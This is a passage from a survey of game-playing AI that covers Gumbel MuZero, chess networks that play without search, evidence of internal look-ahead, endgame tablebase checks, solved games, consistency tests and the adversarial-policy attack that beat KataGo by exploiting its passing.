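The Go result is the main evidence that model error need not matter much in practice. MuZero matched a program that had the true rules, even in searches a hundred times longer than those it trained with. But the result comes from games between strong programs, and such games mostly reach the kinds of position both programs had trained on.

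### Learning from two visits

Since shallow searches contribute so much to training, a natural next step is to make them as small as possible. Danihelka, Guez and colleagues (2022), in *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel*, found that AlphaZero's method can fail when the search makes fewer visits than there are moves. In their example, three moves have policy probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and true values of 0, 0 and 1. Sampling a move from the policy earns 0.2 on average. A program that tries only the two most probable moves and plays the better one earns 0, so searching makes its play worse.

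Gumbel MuZero, a version of MuZero, chooses which moves to try by adding a random number, drawn from a Gumbel distribution, to the logarithm of each move's probability under the policy. Playing the move with the highest total would be the same as picking a move at random according to the policy's probabilities. The program instead tries the few moves with the highest totals, adds a bonus to each that rises with the value it found, and plays the move with the highest new total.

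The program always tries the move the policy alone would have picked, and switches to another only if that move's value is at least as high. If the values are correct, the chosen move is on average at least as good as the policy's. In the example, two visits raise the average from 0.2 to as much as 0.49 if the bonus is large enough. With more visits, the program starts with up to 16 moves and repeatedly drops the weaker half.

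In 9×9 Go, which has 82 possible moves at the start, ordinary MuZero failed to learn when it trained with 16 or fewer visits per move, while Gumbel MuZero learned reliably with two. Both programs used 800 visits per move in the games that measured their strength. In the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, Gumbel MuZero learned reliably with two visits in both training and the scored games, while MuZero failed with four or fewer. *On Reinforcement Learning for the Game of 2048* (2022) reports similar success with two visits in 2048, where new tiles appear at random.

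Recent work keeps the basic design and extends it. *One Model for All Tasks* (2025) applies hidden-state search to a program that learns many tasks at once, and *TransZero* (2025) uses a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, to expand many parts of the tree in parallel. *Iterative Gumbel Planning for Continuous Control* (2026) applies the Gumbel method to continuous actions, such as how hard to turn a joint, where a program can't list every option and has to sample a few. The method's guarantee depends on reliable value estimates, but Hamrick and colleagues found that these estimates are often unreliable for unfamiliar actions.

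## Chess networks that play without search

A chess network can play without search by choosing the move its policy rates highest, or by rating each legal move once and choosing the best. Such programs show how much of an engine's strength lies in learned judgement. The strongest of them would beat most people at fast chess, but the same networks play far better with even a small search.

### Simon's 50,000 patterns

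Simon thought judgement of this kind explained most of human chess skill. In 1973 he and the psychologist William Chase showed players a position from a real game for five seconds, then asked them to rebuild it from memory. On the first attempt, a master placed about 16 pieces correctly, a good amateur about 8 and a beginner about 4. When the pieces were arranged at random, the master lost this advantage.

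Chase and Simon concluded that a master sees a position as a few familiar groups of pieces, or chunks. Simon's estimates of how many chunks a master knows ranged from 10,000 to 100,000, though he usually said about 50,000. On this account, a familiar pattern brings a plausible move to mind, and the master searches only a few lines to check it. A policy network also picks out plausible moves, but a program that plays without search doesn't check them by looking ahead.

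### Learning from Stockfish's evaluations

The best-known experiment is by Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, a DeepMind paper first released as *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*. They took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16 evaluate every legal move in every position for 50 milliseconds. This produced 15.3 billion evaluations, which would have taken a single copy of Stockfish about 24 years. They converted each evaluation into an estimated chance of winning:

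win % = 100 / (1 + e^(−0.00368c))

where c is Stockfish's score in hundredths of a pawn. A lead of one pawn gives 59%, and a lead of three pawns gives 75%.

They then trained transformers to predict these percentages from the position and the move. The network gives a probability to each of 128 equal intervals between 0% and 100%, and the program takes the weighted average. To choose a move, the program runs the network once for each legal move, without examining the opponent's replies, and plays the one with the highest predicted percentage.

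The largest network, with 270 million parameters, reached a Lichess rating of 2895 in blitz games against humans. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, where a solution counted only if every move was correct. Memorization can't explain the puzzle result, since only 1.33% of the puzzle positions appeared in the training data.

Against other programs on Lichess, the same network was rated only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues offer several possible reasons. People tend to resign lost positions, while programs play on. Few people on Lichess play against programs, so the two groups' ratings may not be comparable. The network also makes occasional tactical mistakes, which programs may punish more reliably. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) avoids the word "grandmaster" for networks of this kind because nobody has tested one in games at classical time limits.

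The network was also clearly weaker than its teacher, Stockfish with 50 milliseconds per legal move. Stockfish was rated 2711 at that setting in a tournament among the programs, so by the Elo formula the network would average about 9 points per 100 games against it.

The network's input was only the current position, so it couldn't tell when a move would repeat an earlier position and allow a draw. Its training labels also gave every forced mate a 100% chance of winning, whether it took three moves or ten, so the network sometimes switched between winning plans without finishing the game. When its top five moves all scored above 99%, the program therefore used Stockfish's search to confirm this and choose among them.

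### Leela's transformer networks

AlphaZero and the early versions of Leela Chess Zero used convolutional networks, which mainly combine information from neighbouring squares. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, a 2024 report from the Leela project, argues that such networks suit Go better than chess, where a bishop can attack from across the board. A transformer can relate any two squares directly.

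*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes a Leela transformer with 191 million parameters that represents each of the 64 squares separately and adjusts how strongly it relates them to one another according to the position. It was rated 2374 when playing its policy's first choice, which takes one evaluation per move. This is 75 points above the 270-million-parameter network from Ruoss and colleagues, with about 1/56 of the computation. A convolutional Leela network of similar size was rated 2096.

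Monroe and colleagues found that the better network also added more than 100 Elo to Leela with search, and Leela later beat Stockfish in the final of a cup run by the Top Chess Engine Championship.

Leela's network learns to imitate a search, which isn't quite the same as learning to play well without one. Miłosz and colleagues tried to correct this by training it further on games it played against itself without search. The best version gained only about 17 Elo. When they trained a version on puzzles alone, its puzzle accuracy rose from 93.9% to 96.8%, but it lost 258 Elo in games, so puzzle scores are a poor guide to playing strength.

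### What search adds

Ruoss and colleagues also tested AlphaZero and Leela with and without search, using the same network each time. The table gives their tournament ratings.

| Program | Policy's first choice | Best value after one move | Search of 400 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

The method in the middle column is really a one-ply search, and it adds 126 Elo points for Leela and 215 for AlphaZero. With 400 visits, Leela gains 566 Elo points over its policy alone. By the Elo formula, Leela's policy would score an average of fewer than 4 points per 100 games against the same network with that search. Searching beyond 400 visits helps further, but with the diminishing returns that Braun found.

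The gap appears to be even larger in Go. In DeepMind's 2017 paper on AlphaGo Zero, the network alone had an Elo rating of 3,055, and the full program, with five seconds per move, had a rating of 5,185. Elo differences from separate groups of players aren't strictly comparable, but a gap of more than 2,000 points is very large on any Elo scale.

### Look-ahead inside the network

A network that plays without an external search might still look ahead internally. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues looked for this in T82, a 15-layer Leela transformer. (Ruoss and colleagues also tested a T82 network, but described it as convolutional.) Jenner and colleagues collected about 22,500 puzzles that T82 solved and a weaker network did not. In one, White gives up a knight on g6, a pawn takes it, and White mates with a rook on h4.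 They count each player's turn as a move, so they call these the first, second and third moves.

At every layer, the network has a list of numbers, called activations, for each square. The researchers tested which activations mattered by running the network on a puzzle and on a slightly altered version, for example with one piece removed, in which the network preferred a different move. They then copied one square's activations at one layer from the altered run into the original run. If this made the correct move much less likely, the replaced activations had held information the network needed.

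The square where the third move would land was unusually important. Copying its activations at layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to cut a probability of 50% to 13%. Copying the activations of the most influential of the 61 squares not involved in the first move, the third move or the alteration lowered the log odds by 0.55 on average, enough to cut 50% to about 37%.

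Transformers move information between squares through components called attention heads. One head in layer 12 often carried information from the third move's landing square back to the first move's landing square. Jenner and colleagues set this connection, one of about 1.5 million in the network, to zero. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, the log odds of the correct move fell by over 1.5, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18%.

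A probe, a small model trained to read information out of the network's activations, predicted the third move's landing square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained network. A probe can detect information that the network never uses, so the interventions are stronger evidence that the future move affects the network's choice.

These results come from difficult puzzles that the network solved, most of which involve an early sacrifice. They don't show that the network looks ahead in ordinary positions. Jenner and colleagues also tested only one line of play per puzzle, so they did not claim that the network compares lines, which they would call search.

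Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found signs that the network looks further ahead and compares alternative lines. The fifth move affected the network's choice in most types of puzzle, and probes could weakly detect the seventh. In puzzles with two good lines, disrupting the squares used by one often made the network choose the other. But the mechanism varied widely with the type of puzzle. The head that Jenner and colleagues identified mattered most when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved, and in some other types no single head had a strong effect.

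In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), Lin, Jin and colleagues found that a newer Leela network processes candidate moves largely in parallel. In one example of how this can fail, the network gave a probability of 28.8% to a queen move that was immediate checkmate and 35.8% to a pawn capture, apparently because it overrated a defensive concern elsewhere on the board.

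### Finding the right move and playing another

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, accept that T82 looks ahead but dispute how far this determines its play. They converted the activations at each layer into move probabilities, as if the network had stopped there. Playing strength rose from 1117 after layer 11 to 1670 after layer 13 and 2268 at the end. Yet in thousands of puzzles, a middle layer ranked the correct move first and the final output did not.

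Look-ahead still worked in these puzzles. The third move's landing square had an unusually large effect, and probes could usually decode that move. But the last layers shifted towards safer play, and in 68.3% of cases the network replaced the solution with a quiet move. When Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the activations to put less weight on the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of these puzzles. On a general set of puzzles, the same adjustment led the network to solve 519 that it had previously failed, but also to fail 129 that it had previously solved.

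They also took the puzzles the network had got wrong in this way and ran the search used in Leela's training on them. The search gave the correct move 93.1% of its visits on average, so the network would have learned the right answer if such positions had come up in training. Preferring safe moves is presumably right in most games, but the network also does so in positions where a short search would have found the exception.

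### Unfamiliar positions

Learned patterns should be least reliable in positions unlike those in training. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a 270-million-parameter network on data without positions that can arise only through pawn promotion, such as those with three white queens. In ordinary positions, the network's move matched Stockfish's first choice 56.3% of the time. With extra pieces of one type, this fell to 30.5%, although 97.2% of its moves were legal. In artificial positions with up to 15 knights, it matched Stockfish's first choice 2% of the time.

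The network coped much better with unusual positions that had one clear solution, solving 54.7% of these puzzles and 58.8% of ordinary ones. Some of the drop elsewhere may therefore come from positions where many moves are about equally good. Chess960, which shuffles the pieces on the back rank, is a fairer test of general skill. Ruoss and colleagues report a rating of 2054 in normal chess and 1539 in Chess960.

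Networks that take a list of moves as input, and must infer the position from it, can also play illegal moves when the sequence is strange. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, built opponents that play only legal moves but try to provoke an illegal reply. The most direct opponent picks the move after which the network assigns the highest probability to an illegal reply. It succeeded in at least 97% of attempts against networks trained on random games. None of the 24 networks they tested was reliable, but training on more games helped, and one trained on 16 million human games played an illegal move in only about 11% of games against random moves.

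Leela and the network from Ruoss and colleagues receive the board position as input and choose only among legal moves, so in unfamiliar positions they play bad moves rather than illegal ones. Search can correct some of these misjudgements. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reviews tests in which Leela and Stockfish gave different values to equivalent positions, such as a pawnless position and its mirror image. Stockfish became much more consistent when it searched deeper.

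### Learned patterns or a teacher's search

The networks trained by Ruoss and colleagues improved with size, with ratings of 2025 at 9 million parameters, 2259 at 136 million and 2299 at 270 million. But the last doubling added only 40 points, and Ruoss and colleagues doubted that size alone would close the gap to Stockfish. The results therefore don't establish that a network can do without search once it has learned enough patterns.

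The other reading is that the network has learned the results of a teacher's earlier searches and adds a short look-ahead of its own. The first part describes how these networks were trained. Stockfish searched every move that Ruoss and colleagues used as a label, and Monroe and colleagues trained on games in which an earlier Leela network searched 600 nodes per move. The evidence for internal look-ahead is good, but it covers only Leela's networks, mostly on tactical puzzles.

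A network has a fixed number of layers, so any look-ahead inside it has to be short. Results on forced mates are consistent with this. Miłosz and colleagues found that Leela's newer network solved 99.9% of mates in one, 92.6% of mates in three and 58.0% of mates in five. Part of this decline occurs because a mate in five requires five correct moves in a row. Dividing the success rate for each mate length by the success rate for mates one move shorter gives a rough success rate for the first move alone, which still falls from about 94% for mates in three to 75% for mates in five. An alpha-beta search deep enough to reach the mate would find all of them.

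The second reading fits the evidence better, and it is also closer to Simon's account than it may seem. A master's patterns come from years of playing and analysing games, so they too presumably store the results of earlier search. Simon claimed that patterns made a small search enough, not that they made search unnecessary. Leela's 400-visit search is tiny for an engine and only about four times the hundred branches that Newell and Simon thought a grandmaster might explore, yet it added 566 Elo. So far, every chess program known to beat the best human players uses search.

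## Engine play checked against known correct answers

Matches only compare programs with one another. To count a program's objectively wrong moves, researchers need positions whose true value they know. In chess, these are positions with only a few pieces left. Researchers have also solved some other games from the first move.

### Building a tablebase backwards

A tablebase gives the proven result of every position with a small number of chess pieces. Its builders don't search forwards from each position. They start from finished games and work backwards, a method called retrograde analysis. For one set of pieces, such as two kings and a queen, it works as follows:

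1. List every legal position of those pieces, with either side to move. Label checkmates as lost for the player to move and stalemates as drawn.
2. Label a position as won if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent.
3. Label a position as lost if every legal move leads to a position that is won for the opponent.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no new labels appear. The remaining positions are draws, because neither side can force a win.

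Captures and promotions lead to other sets of pieces, so the builders of a tablebase solve those sets first. No step relies on an estimate, but the table must cover every position, so it grows enormously with each extra piece. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) reports that early seven-piece tablebases took up over a hundred terabytes. It used six-piece tablebases to study human mistakes, and notes that even the best players make errors in these endgames. According to revoof's *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, Bojun Guo and Ronald de Man later completed the first free seven-piece tablebase.

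### Leela Chess Zero against the tablebases

*On the Road to Perfection?* (Haque, Wei and Müller, 2022) tested Leela Chess Zero on endgames with three and four pieces, counting the kings. The test used every position in which a bad move could change the result, about 20.7 million. A move counted as a mistake only if it turned a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss, so Leela didn't have to find the quickest win. The table shows the mistakes a strong network made with four pieces.

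| Pieces besides the kings | Positions | Mistakes by the policy alone | Mistakes with 400 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen against queen | 2,055,004 | 3,075 | 36 |
| Queen against rook | 1,579,833 | 4,011 | 46 |
| Rook against rook | 2,429,734 | 252 | 0 |
| Pawn against pawn | 4,733,080 | 20,884 | 423 |
| Pawn against queen | 4,320,585 | 6,132 | 13 |
| Pawn against rook | 5,514,997 | 13,227 | 196 |
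| Total | 20,633,233 | 47,581 | 714 |

The policy erred in about one position in 430, and the search in about one in 29,000. With three pieces, the policy made five mistakes and the search made none. A weak network from early in training erred in 10% of the four-piece positions without search and 0.8% with it. These rates weight every position equally, so they don't measure how often Leela would err in real games, which reach some endgames far more often than others.

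Haque and colleagues looked most closely at the queen against rook endgame, where the search corrected all the policy's mistakes in positions with short wins. The remaining errors came in positions where the win takes many moves. The policy also made more errors at distances from mate that few positions share, perhaps because such positions were rare in its training.

In a few positions, a small search led to a worse choice than the policy alone. In one of them, pushing a pawn to d4 wins, while the king move Kb3 only draws. The policy gave the pawn move a slightly higher probability, 35.6% to 34.8%, but the value estimate was higher for the king move, at 0.15 to 0.11. Leela played the king move in searches of up to 1,600 visits. After about 2,200 visits the tree was deep enough to confirm the win, and from 2,700 visits Leela played the pawn move. In another position, Leela needed about 12,000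 visits to find a winning move.

Haque (2021) extended the test to five pieces in a master's thesis, also called *On the Road to Perfection?*. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) reports that this line of work found some five-piece endgames far too hard for even the strongest network with a deep search.

### Newer tests in chess and Go

Sadmine, Husna and Müller (2023), in *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, compared the two engines on endgames of three to five pieces, mostly without search. Stockfish has no policy network, so it presumably chose moves by evaluating the positions one move ahead. Stockfish erred in 1.47% of won positions and 1.67% of drawn ones, while Leela erred in 1.32% and 1.07%. A search of 400 nodes greatly reduced both engines' mistakes in four of the harder sets of positions.

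With a queen and rook against a lone pawn, Stockfish gave up the win in 2,388 of about 930,000 positions. In 87% of these, it was already attacking the pawn, which a human player would normally take. But Sadmine and colleagues had set both engines to a rating of 2850, well below Stockfish's full strength, so the error rates are weak evidence of how it normally plays.

No tablebase covers Go on a full-sized board, but some late endgames split into separate small areas. An exact solver can solve each area separately and combine the results. Husna and Müller used such a solver to test KataGo on 22 puzzles that White can win by half a point. KataGo's strong network found a winning move 58% of the time without search and 74% of the time with 100 visits. As the number of visits increased further, up to 102,400, the success rate rose and then fell. In one puzzle with a single winning move, nearly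 all the visits beyond 25,600 went to a losing move.

On a set of easier positions, KataGo chose a correct move 98% of the time with 100 visits. When it played these positions out against the solver, with 500 visits per move, it kept the win in only 90.8% of the games. A program that almost always chooses correctly can lose a noticeable share of games when a single mistake is enough to lose the win.

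*Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (2023) checked AlphaZero's method on every legal position in tic-tac-toe. The value estimates were least reliable in positions that training had rarely or never reached, and in some won positions the network confidently predicted a loss. Tic-tac-toe is so small that limited network capacity is unlikely to be the cause.

### What it took to solve checkers and Othello

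Solving a game means establishing its result under perfect play. A weak solution also provides a strategy that achieves this result from the starting position, while a strong solution gives the result of every position, as a tablebase does.

In *Checkers Is Solved*, Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues (2007) proved that checkers is a draw if both sides play perfectly. Their program Chinook was much stronger than any human by 1996, but the proof took another 11 years. The team worked backwards to build a database of all 39 trillion positions with ten or fewer pieces, and searched forwards from the start until every line they needed reached a proven result.

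Like an alpha-beta search, the proof had to cover every legal reply to the moves that hold the draw, including replies that no sensible player would consider. Unlike a search during a game, it couldn't rely on estimates, so Schaeffer and colleagues used Chinook's estimates only to decide what to prove next. They first treated every score above a threshold as a win and every equally bad score as a loss, and proved the result on that assumption. They then raised the threshold and repeated the process until the proof no longer depended on estimates.

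Othello has about 10²⁸ positions. In *Othello is Solved*, Takizawa (2023) used Edax, one of the strongest Othello programs, to estimate the values of nearly three million positions with 50 empty squares. Takizawa then chose 2,587 of them whose predicted results, if correct, would prove the game a draw. Checking these predictions required solving 1.5 billion positions with 36 empty squares exactly, and Edax searched about a billion positions for each one. All 2,587 predictions were correct.

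Much of this work went into positions where Edax rated one side as clearly ahead. A strong player would have dismissed them, but the proof required solving them because Edax's estimate might have been wrong. Some took surprisingly long to solve, and Takizawa suggests that Edax's evaluation has large systematic errors in positions that are unlikely to arise in real games.

Even these proofs examined only a small part of each game. The forward search in checkers covered roughly 10¹⁴ positions, or one for every five million in the game, and the Othello proof searched about one position in seven billion. The correctness of the results does not depend on heuristics, but the proofs would not have been feasible without good guesses about where to search.

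Nobody has solved chess. The number of chess positions is roughly the square of the number of checkers positions, and Takizawa thinks solving chess might need theoretical breakthroughs as well as faster computers.

### Fortresses and Penrose positions

In a fortress, the player with less material sets up a defence that the opponent can't break. Engines often evaluate these positions as winning for the stronger side because it has so much more material. Searching deeper doesn't necessarily help, because the stronger side can shuffle its pieces for dozens of moves while the evaluation stays high. A player can claim a draw only after 50 moves by each side without a capture or pawn move, which is 100 plies away and far beyond the search horizon in most lines.

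An extreme case is a position associated with the mathematician Roger Penrose. White has only a king and four pawns. Black has a queen, two rooks and three bishops, but pawns trap the queen and rooks, and all three bishops move on dark squares. White draws by keeping the king on light squares.

In *Diversifying AI* (2023), Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues trained a version of AlphaZero and tested it on a set of such puzzles, with a million visits per puzzle. It solved 3.64% of them, although humans can solve most. In the original Penrose position, the network predicted a win for White, while the search predicted a loss.

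The researchers then let AlphaZero start some of its training games from the puzzle positions, without showing it the solutions. Its success rate rose to 96.23%. When they trained it on some of the puzzles and tested it on the others, it solved 88.24%. But when they trained it on one Penrose position and tested it on another, its success rate was only 11.76%. The failures therefore came mostly from a lack of relevant experience, and practice helped only with similar positions.

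Engines have improved since then. Stockfish's developers say that version 18 evaluates fortresses and detects stalemates significantly better than earlier versions.

### A team of different AlphaZero players

AlphaZero normally learns one way of playing, with one set of blind spots. Zahavy and colleagues tested whether a varied team would have fewer. They trained ten players in a single network, with an extra input identifying the player. Together, the ten played as many training games as one ordinary AlphaZero.

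Nine of the players received a bonus for playing differently from their teammates, on top of the usual reward for winning. For player i, whose most similar teammate is j, the bonus in a position is

r = (1 − (D/ℓ)³) × φ · (ψᵢ − ψⱼ)

where φ records which pieces stand on which squares, ψᵢ and ψⱼ are the averages of φ over each player's games, and D is the distance between those averages. If player i puts a bishop on g2 more often than player j, the formula rewards player i for doing so again. The bonus falls to zero when D reaches the target distance ℓ, and beyond that it pulls the players back together. This keeps them from becoming different simply by playing badly. The remaining player, player 0, tried only to win.

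The players developed different habits in castling, pawn structure and openings. To solve a puzzle, each player on the team searches separately, and a rule picks one player's answer by comparing their search results. With 100 million visits, the team solved 9.16% more puzzles than player 0 on a set of 200 that chess enthusiasts had collected because they were hard for engines. On the other four sets, the team gained less than 2% or nothing. Often one of the players had found the solution, but the rule picked another player's answer.

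The team also scored 50 Elo above ordinary AlphaZero in games from 74 lopsided openings, compared with 30 for player 0 alone. For each opening, the researchers chose the player that had done best in other games from that opening, so this gain depends on knowing the opening in advance.

A team will solve more puzzles than one player simply by having more attempts. To control for this, Zahavy and colleagues also gave player 0 several attempts with different random choices. The varied team still solved more, so at least part of its advantage came from its players having different weaknesses.

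### Different evaluations of the same position

Researchers can find some errors without knowing the right answer. If an engine gives different values to two positions that must have the same value, at least one of its evaluations is wrong. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) tested Leela this way in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, using 400 visits per position. The evaluations use AlphaZero's scale of −1 to +1.

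| Change to the position | Positions tested | Evaluations differ by over 0.05 | Evaluations differ by over 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate or mirror a board without pawns | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.09% |
| Play Leela's recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.03% |
| Play the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.01% |
| Swap the two sides | 400,000 | 0.4% | under 0.01% |

Large contradictions were rare, but they could affect play. In one position from a master game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, it put Black's chance at 0%, because the move let White force mate.

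Searching eight times as many nodes reduced the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. An algorithm designed to find contradictions found up to nine times as many as random sampling, so the average failure rate understates how many a targeted search can find. Fluri and colleagues' test would also miss any error that Leela repeats in both versions of a position.

### How close engines are to perfect chess

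The best evidence that engines are close to perfect is how often they draw. In the forum thread *Stockfish 17.1*, Uski reports that 391 of 400 games between Stockfish 17 and 17.1, played from ordinary openings, were draws. Most experts believe chess is a draw with best play. If they are right, in nearly all these games neither engine made a losing mistake that the other could exploit.

Perfect endgame knowledge also adds little to an engine's play. Uski's *Brand-new Stockfish tablebase test* quotes a test in which access to six-piece tablebases made no measurable difference to Stockfish 17.1 over 50,000 fast games. The Othello proof supports the same conclusion, since all of Edax's selected predictions were correct.

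But two closely related engines can share the same blind spots, and a draw between them doesn't show that either played perfectly. After researchers solved Awari, a game in which players sow and capture seeds, they checked two top programs that people had assumed were almost perfect. Husna and Müller recount that these programs had chosen a correct move only 82% and 87% of the time. The programs date from around 2000, so the figures can't be applied to modern chess engines, but they show that experts can badly misjudge how close a program is to perfect play.

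Unbalanced openings provide better evidence of remaining errors. They give one side an advantage close to the border between a draw and a win, so a small mistake is more likely to change the result. In *Stockfish 5 months progress?*, Uski found that only 201 of 400 games played from such openings between two recent Stockfish versions were draws. New versions also keep beating old ones in game pairs, as Stockfish 19 did against version 18.

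An engine that loses a pair of games must have made a mistake. Both games start from the same opening with colours swapped, so two perfect players would share the points equally, whatever the opening's true value. An engine that scores more than half has done better than that value in at least one game, which is possible only if its opponent erred. Stockfish 18 therefore made mistakes that changed results, and so did Stockfish 19 in the pairs it lost. These results don't show how often either engine would do so from ordinary openings or with more time.

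The evidence best supports the claim that, from ordinary openings, top engines very seldom make a losing mistake that another top engine can exploit. It doesn't support the broader claim that they play almost perfectly in every position.

### Why Elo can't settle the question

Elo differences depend on the choice of openings, as the matches between Stockfish 14 and 17 showed. In *Testing depend largely on good Openings* (2022), the engine developer Larry Kaufman noted that the top five engines on one rating list, including four versions of Stockfish, were within four points of each other. In *Strategies for Testing with UHO Openings and Bullet Time Controls* (2025), forum members report that Stockfish 17.1 and its rival Torch were 14 points apart on a list with less biased openings and about 50 points apart when games began from unbalanced openings.

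The best engine's rating gap to a perfect player would depend on the openings in the same way. If a perfect player won 2% of games against it from ordinary openings and drew the rest, the perfect player would score 51% and be rated only about 7 points higher. If it scored 65% from unbalanced openings, its lead would be about 108 points. Neither lead can be measured, because nobody has a perfect player to test. Ratings from different groups of players can't be used to estimate the gap either, because each group's ratings have their own scale, as *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (2026) points out.

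A perfect player might have a lower rating than an imperfect one. Takizawa's Othello program never loses, but it isn't guaranteed to exploit an opponent's blunder. Similarly, a chess program that chose at random among the moves that keep a draw would never lose from the starting position, but it would pose few problems for weaker opponents and would draw many games that Stockfish would win.

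## The attack that beat KataGo

Training an opponent to look for an engine's mistakes is more direct than testing the engine on random positions, which finds them only by luck. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained such an opponent against KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. Their opponent was an adversarial policy, a way of playing meant only to beat one particular opponent, called the victim. The policy won nearly every game against KataGo, even though beginners can beat the policy.

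### Capture and life in Go

Go players take turns placing stones on the intersections of a 19×19 grid. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the whole group and takes it off the board.

An eye is an empty point or small empty area that a group encloses. If a group has only one eye, the opponent can fill its outside liberties and then play inside the eye to capture the group. A group with two separate eyes is alive, because the opponent would have to fill both at once. A group without two eyes can still survive by connecting to a living group or by capturing some of the stones around it. When two such groups surround each other, the players race to fill each other's liberties.

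The game ends when both players pass in turn. Each player gets a point for every intersection they occupy or surround, and White gets extra points, typically 7.5, for moving second.

### KataGo

David Wu built KataGo on AlphaZero's method. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) reports that KataGo surpassed ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reconstruction of AlphaZero, after 19 days of training on at most 28 graphics cards, using about a fiftieth of the computation.

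Much of the saving came from playing games faster and learning more from each one. Each game gives the value estimate only one result to learn from, so KataGo searches fully on a quarter of its turns and much less on the rest, which leaves time for more games. Its network also learns to predict the final score and who will own each point on the board. If KataGo loses because it misjudged one corner, the final ownership of each point shows which corner it was.

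Volunteers later donated far more computing power, and by late 2022 KataGo's training had used the equivalent of at least 15,881 days on a single graphics card. Wang and colleagues estimated that its network played like a weak professional without search and passed the best humans at about 128 visits per move. They estimated its rating at about 4,500 with 512 visits, compared with 3,845 for the top human.

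### Exploitability

Elo ratings come from games against opponents who are trying to play well. Exploitability measures the worst case. It is how much a best possible opponent gains against a fixed player, compared with perfect play by that player:

e(π) = v* − min v(π, σ)

Here v(π, σ) is the average score of player π against opponent σ, the minimum is over all possible opponents, and v* is the average score that perfect play guarantees. White's bonus includes a half point, so games can't be drawn, and perfect play guarantees a win with one colour but not the other, for an average score of 0.5. If some opponent wins 97% of its games against π, playing each colour equally often, then π scores 0.03 and its exploitability is at least 0.47 out of a possible 0.5.

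Calculating exploitability exactly requires searching the entire game tree, which is infeasible in Go. The exact figure would also be uninformative. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues point out in *Approximate Exploitability* (2020) that a strong chess player who loses to one clever line of play is exactly as exploitable as a player who always resigns. They suggest measuring how much training an opponent needs to find a winning line. Once one player's strategy is fixed, the game becomes a single-player problem, and AlphaZero's methods can search for the best reply to that strategy.

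They tried this on their own copy of AlphaZero. In their 2020 experiments, the trained opponent won at Go by steering the game to a nearly full board where the copy wrongly expected to win after passing. Human players would have removed the opponent's dead stones and given the copy the win, but most computer Go software doesn't remove dead stones. In chess, the method beat a network from early in training but none of the later ones. Timbers and colleagues think the opponent had nothing to learn from because it never won a game against the later networks. Wang and colleagues report that the opponent in a later version of the work won 90% of Go games against AlphaZero without search and 65% against AlphaZero with 800 visits.

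### Training against a fixed victim

The adversary that Wang and colleagues trained can only place stones and pass, like any player. During training, the researchers could run KataGo's network on any position, as anyone with a copy of the program can, but they did not use its weights directly. The adversary's own network started from random weights and needs about a fiftieth as much arithmetic per position as KataGo's.

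The adversary trained by playing against a fixed copy of KataGo rather than against itself. It learned only from its own moves, because learning from KataGo's moves would have taught it to imitate KataGo.

The researchers also changed AlphaZero's search, which chooses the opponent's replies by the same rule as its own moves and so models an opponent who judges positions the same way. The adversary's search keeps that rule, called PUCT, for the adversary's turns. On the victim's turns, it runs KataGo's policy network on the position and samples a reply from the resulting probabilities.

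Suppose only one reply defeats a trap, and KataGo's policy gives that reply a probability of 2%. Minimax would reject the trap because it assumes the opponent will find the reply. The adversary's search finds that the trap works 98% of the time, so it can choose moves that are objectively weak but effective against KataGo.

Drawing replies from the policy accurately models KataGo without search, but it underestimates KataGo with search. The researchers also tried simulating KataGo's whole search at each of its turns. This is more accurate, but if KataGo makes 1,000 visits per move, the adversary's search needs about 1,000 times as much computation.

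An untrained adversary would have lost every game against the strongest KataGo network and learned slowly, so the researchers started it against an early, weak network. It moved on to a later network whenever it won more than half its games. After it reached the strongest one, the researchers gave KataGo 2 visits per move, then 4, then 8, and eventually 131,072. They raised the required win rate to 75% for these later stages.

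A program could also succeed in this training by becoming better at Go than KataGo, which would not reveal any particular weakness in KataGo. Wang and colleagues were looking for non-transitivity, where A beats B and B beats C, but C beats A, as in rock-paper-scissors. They wanted an adversary that beats KataGo but loses to people KataGo would beat.

### The pass attack

The first adversary was trained with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo, and it won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo without search. It secures one corner and scatters stones that KataGo could easily capture around the rest of the board. KataGo passes, the adversary passes too, and the game ends.

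Human players would agree that the scattered stones are dead and remove them. The rules in these games score the board as it stands, so KataGo gets no points for an empty area that also touches enemy stones. The adversary keeps its corner and wins. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost in 247. After its last move before passing, it predicted a win by 134.5 points on average, but it lost by 86 once it passed.

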